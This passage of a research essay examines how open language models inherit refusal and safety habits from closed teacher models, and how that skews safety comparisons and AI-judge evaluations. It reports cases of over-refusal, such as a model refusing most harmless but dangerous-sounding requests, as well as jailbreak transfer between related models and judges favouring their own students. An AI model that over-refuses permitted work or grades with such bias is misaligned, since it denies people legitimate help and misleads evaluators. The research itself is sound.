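Other studies compare answers by people and by closed models without varying pre-training. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) fine-tuned the first LLaMA models, whose web data predates ChatGPT, and tested how often they produced toxic text when prompted to. The results for the 13-billion-parameter model varied widely:

| Training answers | Main source | Toxic output |
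|---|---|---|
| None | | 82.6% |
| Dolly | People | 78.9% |
| Open Assistant | People | 5.2% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 1.2% |
| ShareGPT | Mostly ChatGPT | 2.5% |

The Open Assistant result shows that answers written by people can make a model nearly as cautious as answers from a closed model can, as convergent training predicts. Comparing only Dolly with ShareGPT would suggest that models need a closed teacher to become cautious. The content of the answers seems to matter as well as who wrote them. But the datasets also contain different requests, and less toxic output isn't the same as refusing dangerous requests.

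The students trained on GPT text were less toxic than ChatGPT, which produced toxic text 27.7% of the time. The researchers suspect that the students learned to refuse too broadly. If so, a student can inherit a tendency to refuse without learning which requests its teacher refuses.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) measured refusals in newer base models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers added 100 to 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary answers written by GPT-4 or by people. They trained some models on these responses without the requests. These models still learned to refuse unsafe requests, at rates approaching those of models trained on both.

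The models must have used knowledge from pre-training to match refusals to dangerous requests. But the researchers took all the added refusals from the same existing safety dataset, whichever ordinary answers they used. The experiment therefore can't show whether training on a closed model's refusals teaches different limits than training on refusals written by people.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that after Qwen3-8B trained on refusals it had generated itself, it refused 85% of harmful political prompts, up from 9%. It also refused 74% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 2%. A model can therefore become more cautious without learning from a new teacher model. However, Qwen3-8B was already a chat model and may have learned to refuse from other models earlier. Rawat and colleagues note that most leading models may already have learned from one another's outputs, which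 makes it hard to find a starting model without this influence.

The table summarizes what these experiments leave open:

| Behavior | Closest evidence | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Names | The July experiment, with Pythia as a base model from before ChatGPT | Base models that differ only in chatbot text, and answers by the model itself |
| Refusal decisions | Claude's refusals compared with a chat model's own, by Li and colleagues | The same comparison on base models, with people's refusals of the same requests |
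| Refusal wording | LLaMA 1 compared with Vicuna, before and after training on ChatGPT conversations | People's refusals, and a matching base model trained with chatbot text |
| Values | Pre-training varied by Tice and colleagues, and both stages by Itzhak and colleagues | A closed teacher's answers compared with people's on base models that differ only in chatbot text |

Pre-training takes the most computing of any part of the full design. Each base model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on an advanced Nvidia processor. They released the models and the filtered data, so another group could check how much chatbot text the ordinary data contains and, if there is enough, fine-tune copies of both models on refusals by Claude, by people and by the models themselves.

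## What inheritance does to comparisons of open and closed models

If open models learned a behavior from a closed one, finding it in all of them is weaker evidence that chat models in general behave that way. Biologists and anthropologists have a similar problem when they compare related species and cultures, and their methods offer a rough way to correct for it.

### Counting independent cases

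Suppose a researcher tests ten open models and finds that all of them refuse more often when a request mentions a school. If the developers all trained their models on ChatGPT's answers and ChatGPT has this habit, she has little more than one independent case, rather than the ten she would have if the developers had worked independently.

The effective number of independent cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

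where *n* is the number of models and *ρ* is the correlation between any two models' results that comes from their shared origin. Ten unrelated models (*ρ* = 0) count as ten, and ten perfect copies (*ρ* = 1) count as one. If shared teachers produce a correlation of 0.6, which is an assumed value, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, and the ten models count as about 1.6.

| Correlation | 5 models | 10 models | 50 models | Upper limit |
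|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Testing more models hardly helps when the correlation is high, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

Medical researchers make the same correction when they assign whole clinics, rather than individual patients, to a treatment. Patients of one clinic tend to be alike, so a trial needs more of them. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines the correlation as

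$$\rho=\frac{b}{b+w}$$

where *b* is the variance between clinics and *w* the variance within them. For language models, a "clinic" would be a group of students with the same teacher.

Ignoring the correlation makes results look far too precise. Suppose refusal rates have a standard deviation of 10 points across unrelated models, and the researcher's ten models share one teacher, with refusal rates correlated at *ρ* = 0.6. The shared influence reduces the standard deviation among her models to about 6 points. The usual calculation gives her average a standard error of 2 points, but the real standard error is 8 points if she uses that average to estimate the refusal rate of chat models in general.

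The formula treats every pair of models as equally related, so it doesn't account for models having different teachers. If five models were trained on GPT-4's outputs and five on Claude's, and the two groups were unrelated, the ten would count as about 2.9 cases. The right value of *ρ* also depends on the behavior, and is probably higher for the wording of refusals than for the decision to refuse.

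A researcher also can't use the rate at which finished models agree as *ρ*, because some of that agreement comes from convergent training. If ten developers independently taught their models to refuse the same request, their agreement is evidence about what developers' goals lead to, and the correction shouldn't remove it.

### Related species and borrowed customs

*Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) showed how shared ancestry can produce a misleading correlation between traits. The biologist Felsenstein simulated two traits, such as brain size and body size, in 40 species that belonged to two groups of 20 close relatives. The traits had a statistically significant relationship across all 40 species but none within either group. The whole effect came from one difference between the two groups' ancestors, and he calculated that the data contained "more nearly 3 than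 40 independent points".

Choosing species at random doesn't solve the problem. Felsenstein imagined two species that each give rise to 100 nearly identical descendants. Someone who picks 50 of the 200 at random is still sampling from two species without knowing it. Similarly, a random selection of popular open models could consist mostly of models trained on the outputs of two or three companies' models.

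Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who pointed out that societies may share a custom because they got it from the same source. *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) reexamined claims that countries with more parasites develop more authoritarian governments and other protective customs. Several of these links weakened or vanished once the researchers accounted for shared ancestry and distance between countries. They add that anyone who leaves out relatedness is assuming that the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble Belgium than to resemble Zimbabwe, so leaving it out is not a cautious choice.

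*Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents* notes that cultures borrow from unrelated neighbors as well as inheriting from their ancestors. Language models do too, which makes cultures a closer parallel to them than species are. A Qwen model fine-tuned on Claude's answers starts from Qwen's weights but borrows habits from Claude, so a family tree based only on descent would miss Claude's influence.

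Felsenstein allowed that the correction is unnecessary if a trait adapts almost instantly to present conditions, because ancestry then has no lasting effect on it. The equivalent for a language model would be final safety training that completely replaces whatever the model learned from its teacher. Tang and Yen's experiments suggest that this can't be assumed, since later preference training made their students more cautious but didn't erase the differences that came from their teachers.

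Most researchers don't correct for this problem, even though they know about it. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) reviewed the 100 most-cited cross-national studies of economic development and values and found that few controlled for links between countries. Its simulations suggest that the most common controls are also too weak.

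### How often different models make the same mistakes

Two good models will agree on many questions just because both are right, so their shared errors are better evidence of whether they are independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

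| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM, from Stanford | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Sharing a developer raised the agreement by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

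Inheritance could partly explain these shared errors, because strong models may have been trained on one another's outputs or on those of the same few teachers. But Kim and colleagues couldn't estimate its effect, because they had no record of which models had been teachers. Other explanations are just as plausible. Some wrong answers look more convincing than others, most models train on much the same web pages, and if the answer key is mistaken, the best models will all be marked wrong for giving the correct answer.

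Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both failed about 22% of HELM's questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, which leaves about four disagreements in 3,100 questions. By comparison, two Llama models with a known family connection matched 97% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between text-unicorn and Palmyra. A student model rarely copies its teacher that closely, so the two entries may have been running the same underlying model, in which case a comparison that treated them as two cases would have counted one model twice.

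Studies of AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers, have measured the loss of independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine judges was worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes on three sets of language-reasoning questions. In the paper's analysis of panel size, five judges supplied 90% of the independence of all nine, and no number of similar judges could have exceeded about 2.6 votes. By the formula above, that limit implies an average correlation of 0.38 between the judges' errors. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one set and trailed that member by 2.5 and 6.5 points on the other two.

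Larger panels do no better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges supplied only about two effective votes when the researchers scored each judgment as right or wrong. These correlations come from many sources besides shared teachers, so they can't be used as values of *ρ* for refusals, but they make it hard to believe that models from different companies are independent by default.

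### Errors in both directions

Inheritance can make a finding look more general than it is. For example, *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* found that 21 models mostly gave answers reflecting secular values and self-expression. The result still holds as a description of those models, and their users get a narrow range of answers whatever the cause. But it is much weaker evidence that training a chatbot naturally produces such values. Assuming a correlation of 0.6 between models, 21 models count as about 1.6 independent cases, which is about the same as for ten models.

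Copied wording can also hide differences between models. Gudibande and colleagues trained a LLaMA model on ChatGPT's outputs, and it picked up ChatGPT's confident tone but was only about half as accurate. The two models would have looked almost identical in a comparison based on tone.

Whole-answer similarity scores have the same weakness. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* reports separate ratings for style, logic and content in a check of its own measure. A small Qwen model trained once on the evaluation data picked up style before content, scoring 1.62 for style and 1.13 for content on the general requests, on what appear to be two-point scales. Two models can also refuse in the same style while drawing the line between safe and dangerous requests in different places.

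In other cases, inheritance exaggerates the difference between open and closed models. A student that has copied its teacher's refusals without the caution behind them may handle simple requests safely but fail when someone tries to get around its refusals. The student that Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained on DeepSeek-R1's safe answers became much safer on plainly worded requests but only somewhat safer against an automated method that kept rewording them. This weakness came from the way the student learned to refuse, but someone who compared it with a well-defended closed model might conclude that open models in general are fragile.

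The choice of models can produce the same error across a whole survey. Suppose half of a survey's open models are ordinary chat models and half are distilled from stronger reasoning teachers. Kini and colleagues found average safety scores of 80% for the first kind and 20% for the second, and with those scores the open models would average 50%. The 30-point drop from the ordinary chat models' score would reflect how developers trained the distilled models, and would not be evidence about whether publishing a model's weights makes it less safe.

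Inheritance can make open and closed models look too similar or too different, depending on what the open models copied and what the test measures.

### Graders that look for stock phrases

Some safety tests count an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a list. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) give "I'm sorry" and "I cannot provide" as typical phrases, and point out that such tests don't check whether the rest of the answer contains harmful information.

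Lists of refusal phrases detect refusals best in models that learned those phrases. Many lists include expressions typical of ChatGPT, so they will catch most refusals by models trained on ChatGPT's outputs and miss more of those by other models. For instance, a grader that looks for apologies would count a Llama 3 70B refusal that opens with "I'm happy to" as compliance.

Suppose two models each refuse 80 of 100 dangerous requests, and a grader counts any response containing a listed phrase, such as an apology, as a refusal. The first model learned from ChatGPT. It uses a listed phrase in 76 of its refusals and apologizes before giving the instructions in five of its 20 harmful answers, so the grader reports a refusal rate of 81%. The second model uses a listed phrase in 48 of its refusals and never apologizes before a harmful answer, so the grader reports a rate of 48%.

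Fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on reworded refusals shows how large the error could be. A grader that searched only for the new opening, "As an AI language model", would have recorded a 66-point improvement in safety instead of a 2-point one.

Using a second measure can expose the problem. In Jahan and Sun's medical experiment, the student and teacher differed by 80 points in how often they failed to refuse, but by only 20 points in how often a classifier judged their answers unsafe. Readers can't notice such a conflict in studies that report only refusal rates.

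### Judges that favor their own students

Many researchers now use AI judges, which can assess the whole answer instead of searching for listed phrases. But a judge may score a model higher if that model was trained on the judge's outputs, because its answers resemble the judge's own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged contests between the students. For teachers *i* and *j*, the preference leakage score is

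$$\frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right),\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of *i*. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is a fifth higher. The same holds for Gemini and its student, so the score is 20%. A score of zero means that the two judges agree.

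| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores in the last row don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are fair judges, because the measure compares the two with each other and any preference they share cancels out. Both may score the same kind of answer highly and underrate a model that writes differently.

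Most follow-up tests used the Mistral students and the first pair of judges. The bias was strongest when the judge had written the training answers itself, but it also reached students at second hand:

| Link between the judge and the author of the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The author had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same company and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
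| Same company, older series | 2.8% |

The second row is troubling for safety research because a developer may not know that its training data derives from the judge. The score also rose steadily with the share of AI-written answers in the training data, and there was no safe threshold. Students that learned only from a teacher's choices between pairs of answers had a much lower score, 5.2%.

The judges mostly couldn't recognize their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it has a conflict of interest won't help. A small classifier picked the right student out of three 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the bias score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that much of the bias comes from style.

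On real leaderboards the effect seems smaller. Three Vicuna models ranked 1.33 places higher on average when a version of GPT-4 judged them than when people voted. This comparison covers only three models, and the two leaderboards differ in other ways.

Li, Sun and colleagues tested general helpfulness rather than safety. They found the least bias on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, so a judge that checks whether an answer contains usable instructions may be fairer than one that rates how responsible it sounds. In the experiment by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o judged students of OpenAI's o1-mini. Any favoritism should have made the students look safer after training, but they looked less safe, so preference leakage can't explain that result.

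Judges also mark wrong answers as correct when they have made the same mistake. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others, this inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's company.

Researchers can reduce the bias by calibrating the judge against human verdicts. Li, Sun and colleagues used such verdicts on contests between GPT-4's students and other models to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favored its students than it wrongly favored their rivals. The difference was 17.8 percentage points. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3, while instructing the judge to be fair or paraphrasing the answers left the difference slightly higher. Using judges from several companies might also help, but such panels amount to few independent votes, which suggests that the gain would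 be small.

### When a close relative is useful

Inheritance is useful for some purposes, because outsiders can look inside an open student but not its closed teacher. The more closely the student follows its teacher, the better it may serve as a stand-in. Angell and colleagues found that weaknesses discovered in one model carry over to another more often after distillation. Companies and outside testers could therefore use an open student to look for problems that need fixing in its closed teacher.

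Medical researchers use mice in much the same way, and mice are useful because they are related to people. But a field can focus too much on its stand-in. *Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology* (Huey, Garland and Turelli, 2019) describes how the psychologist Frank Beach complained in 1950 that his colleagues studied little except learning in the Norway rat, and proposed renaming the *Journal of Comparative Psychology* the *Journal of Rat Learning*.

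A researcher can't use the same open model as both a stand-in for a closed model and a case independent of it. If a model trained on Claude's outputs has some internal mechanism for refusing, their relationship makes it more likely that Claude has a similar one. For the same reason, finding the mechanism in both adds little evidence that unrelated models have it.

An open model trained on a closed model's outputs can stand in for it in research only if the two are alike in the behavior being studied. The open model may have copied only the wording of the closed model's refusals. Researchers still need to check predictions from the open model against the closed one, at least by observing its answers.

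### Grouping models by lineage

The simplest correction is to count lineages instead of models. In a study of 12 open models, five might have learned mainly from GPT-4, four from DeepSeek-R1 and three from people. Averaging the results within each group would leave three cases.

This leaves very little data. *Cultural Differences in Strength of Conformity Explained Through Pathogen Stress* notes that grouping countries into world regions leaves only 6 to 10 data points, and that correlations from such small samples are unreliable and often exaggerated. Groups can also be related to each other. If R1 learned from OpenAI's models, the researcher's first two lineages aren't independent.

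Comparing close relatives often wastes less information. In Felsenstein's method, the difference between two sibling species depends only on what happened after they separated, so differences from separate pairs are independent even if the species aren't. Researchers could apply this to distillation by comparing a model before and after training on a teacher's answers, then repeating this with a different base model and a different teacher. Each pair would supply one case. But if every pair uses the same teacher, the results apply only to that teacher.

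The "before" measurement matters because a refusal habit that seems to come from Claude may already be present in the student's base model. Huey and colleagues report a similar problem in biology. Biologists had described several physiological traits of the Galápagos marine iguana as adaptations to diving, but later measurements showed that many of these traits were common in related lizards that don't dive.

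Another option is to look for a pattern in all lineages but one, then test it on the one left out. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) did this when predicting benchmark scores, so that the prediction for a model couldn't rely on the scores of its close relatives. A safety researcher could develop a theory of refusals using models trained on GPT-4 and Claude outputs, then test it on models trained on human-written answers.

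### Family trees inferred from outputs

All of these corrections require some knowledge of which models are related. Felsenstein's reviewers objected to this requirement in the 1980s, when biologists had few reliable family trees. Genetic data later supplied them. For language models, the closest substitute is a tree inferred from their outputs.

Yax and colleagues treated prompts like genes and the words that follow like variants of those genes. They gave each model 128 unfinished passages, sampled 32 continuations of each, and compared the frequencies:

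$$S=\frac{\sum_{g,a}P_1(a\mid g)\,P_2(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g,a}P_1(a\mid g)^2\;\sum_{g,a}P_2(a\mid g)^2}}$$

Here $P_1(a\mid g)$ is how often the first model continues passage *g* with *a*, and $P_2$ is the same for the second model. *S* is 1 if the frequencies match exactly and 0 if the models never give the same continuation. The distance between the models is −log *S*, and a standard algorithm from genetics turns the distances into a tree. When models divide text into different tokens, the method compares the first four characters of each continuation instead.

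The method correctly reconstructed the relationships among five models descended from Mistral 7B, and mostly grouped 111 open and 45 closed models by family. But it is less reliable for closed models, because only 14 of the 45 would continue a passage exactly as given. The rest were available through chat interfaces, which add hidden text to the prompt, so the researchers put them in a separate tree with other chat models. That makes it hard to place an open student next to its closed teacher.

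In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared models by the meaning of their whole answers. They asked 305 open models 600 questions, used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, and compressed the results into a short numerical profile of each model. These profiles distinguished related from unrelated pairs of models with 92% to 93% accuracy, compared with 59% for assuming that models from the same organization are related.

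However, "related" here meant that Hugging Face listed one model as a descendant of the other, which usually means it started from the other's weights. Qwen models trained on DeepSeek's answers appeared near other Qwen models. Vicuna appeared among the Llama base models, but its teacher, ChatGPT, wasn't in the collection. The profiles therefore seem to reflect a model's starting weights more than its teacher. A researcher who grouped models by this tree could put two students of DeepSeek-R1 in different families and count them as independent.

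This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning data affects a model's style much more than its base model does, but the two studies measured different things. Wu and colleagues tried to capture the meaning of answers to benchmark questions, while Sun and colleagues' classifier could use wording and formatting. Neither PhyloLM nor LLM DNA used requests that models should refuse, so a tree based on refusals might look different.

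A branching tree also doesn't fit a model with one set of weights and several teachers. Bromham and colleagues describe a more flexible method, which includes a table of the estimated relatedness between every pair of cases directly in the statistical analysis. They argue that using even rough information about relatedness is better than assuming the cases are unrelated. For language models, researchers could use one table for shared weights and another for shared teachers, and fill in the second from documentation and the tests for distillation.

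### Known teachers and disclosure

Researchers can avoid some guesswork by choosing models whose teachers are documented. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 have the best documentation. Pythia is useful because its training data predates ChatGPT, though it hasn't been trained as an assistant. But well-documented models tend to be smaller than the leading open ones, so a result may not apply to the models most people use. The documented teachers may also have been trained on the outputs of other models that aren't documented.

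Choosing for variety need not reduce accuracy. In the study of 32 judges, swapping at most two made a panel both more accurate and more independent. The judges removed were among the six most accurate but largely duplicated one another, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Safety researchers who always test the top few open models may likewise be testing the same lineage repeatedly.

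Developers could make all of this easier by naming teachers in their model cards, the documentation published with each model. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* called for more transparent technical reports in early 2025. Records are patchy even for which weights a model was built from, which is much less sensitive information than its teachers. According to Wu and colleagues, Vicuna and Microsoft's Orca 2 were missing from Hugging Face's family listings, and their model cards listed Llama as the source without specifying the version.

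To be useful for research on refusals, a model card needs to give the teacher's version as well as its name, whether the teacher wrote answers or only graded them, roughly how many of the safety examples came from it, and whether the developer removed refusals. The Tülu 3 report contains much of this information, so reporting it is manageable.

Companies that trained on a competitor's outputs without permission have a reason not to admit it. They could still publish what share of their safety examples came from other companies' models, without naming those companies. This wouldn't show which models share a teacher model, but it would identify those with little inherited safety training, which are the most useful for an independent test.
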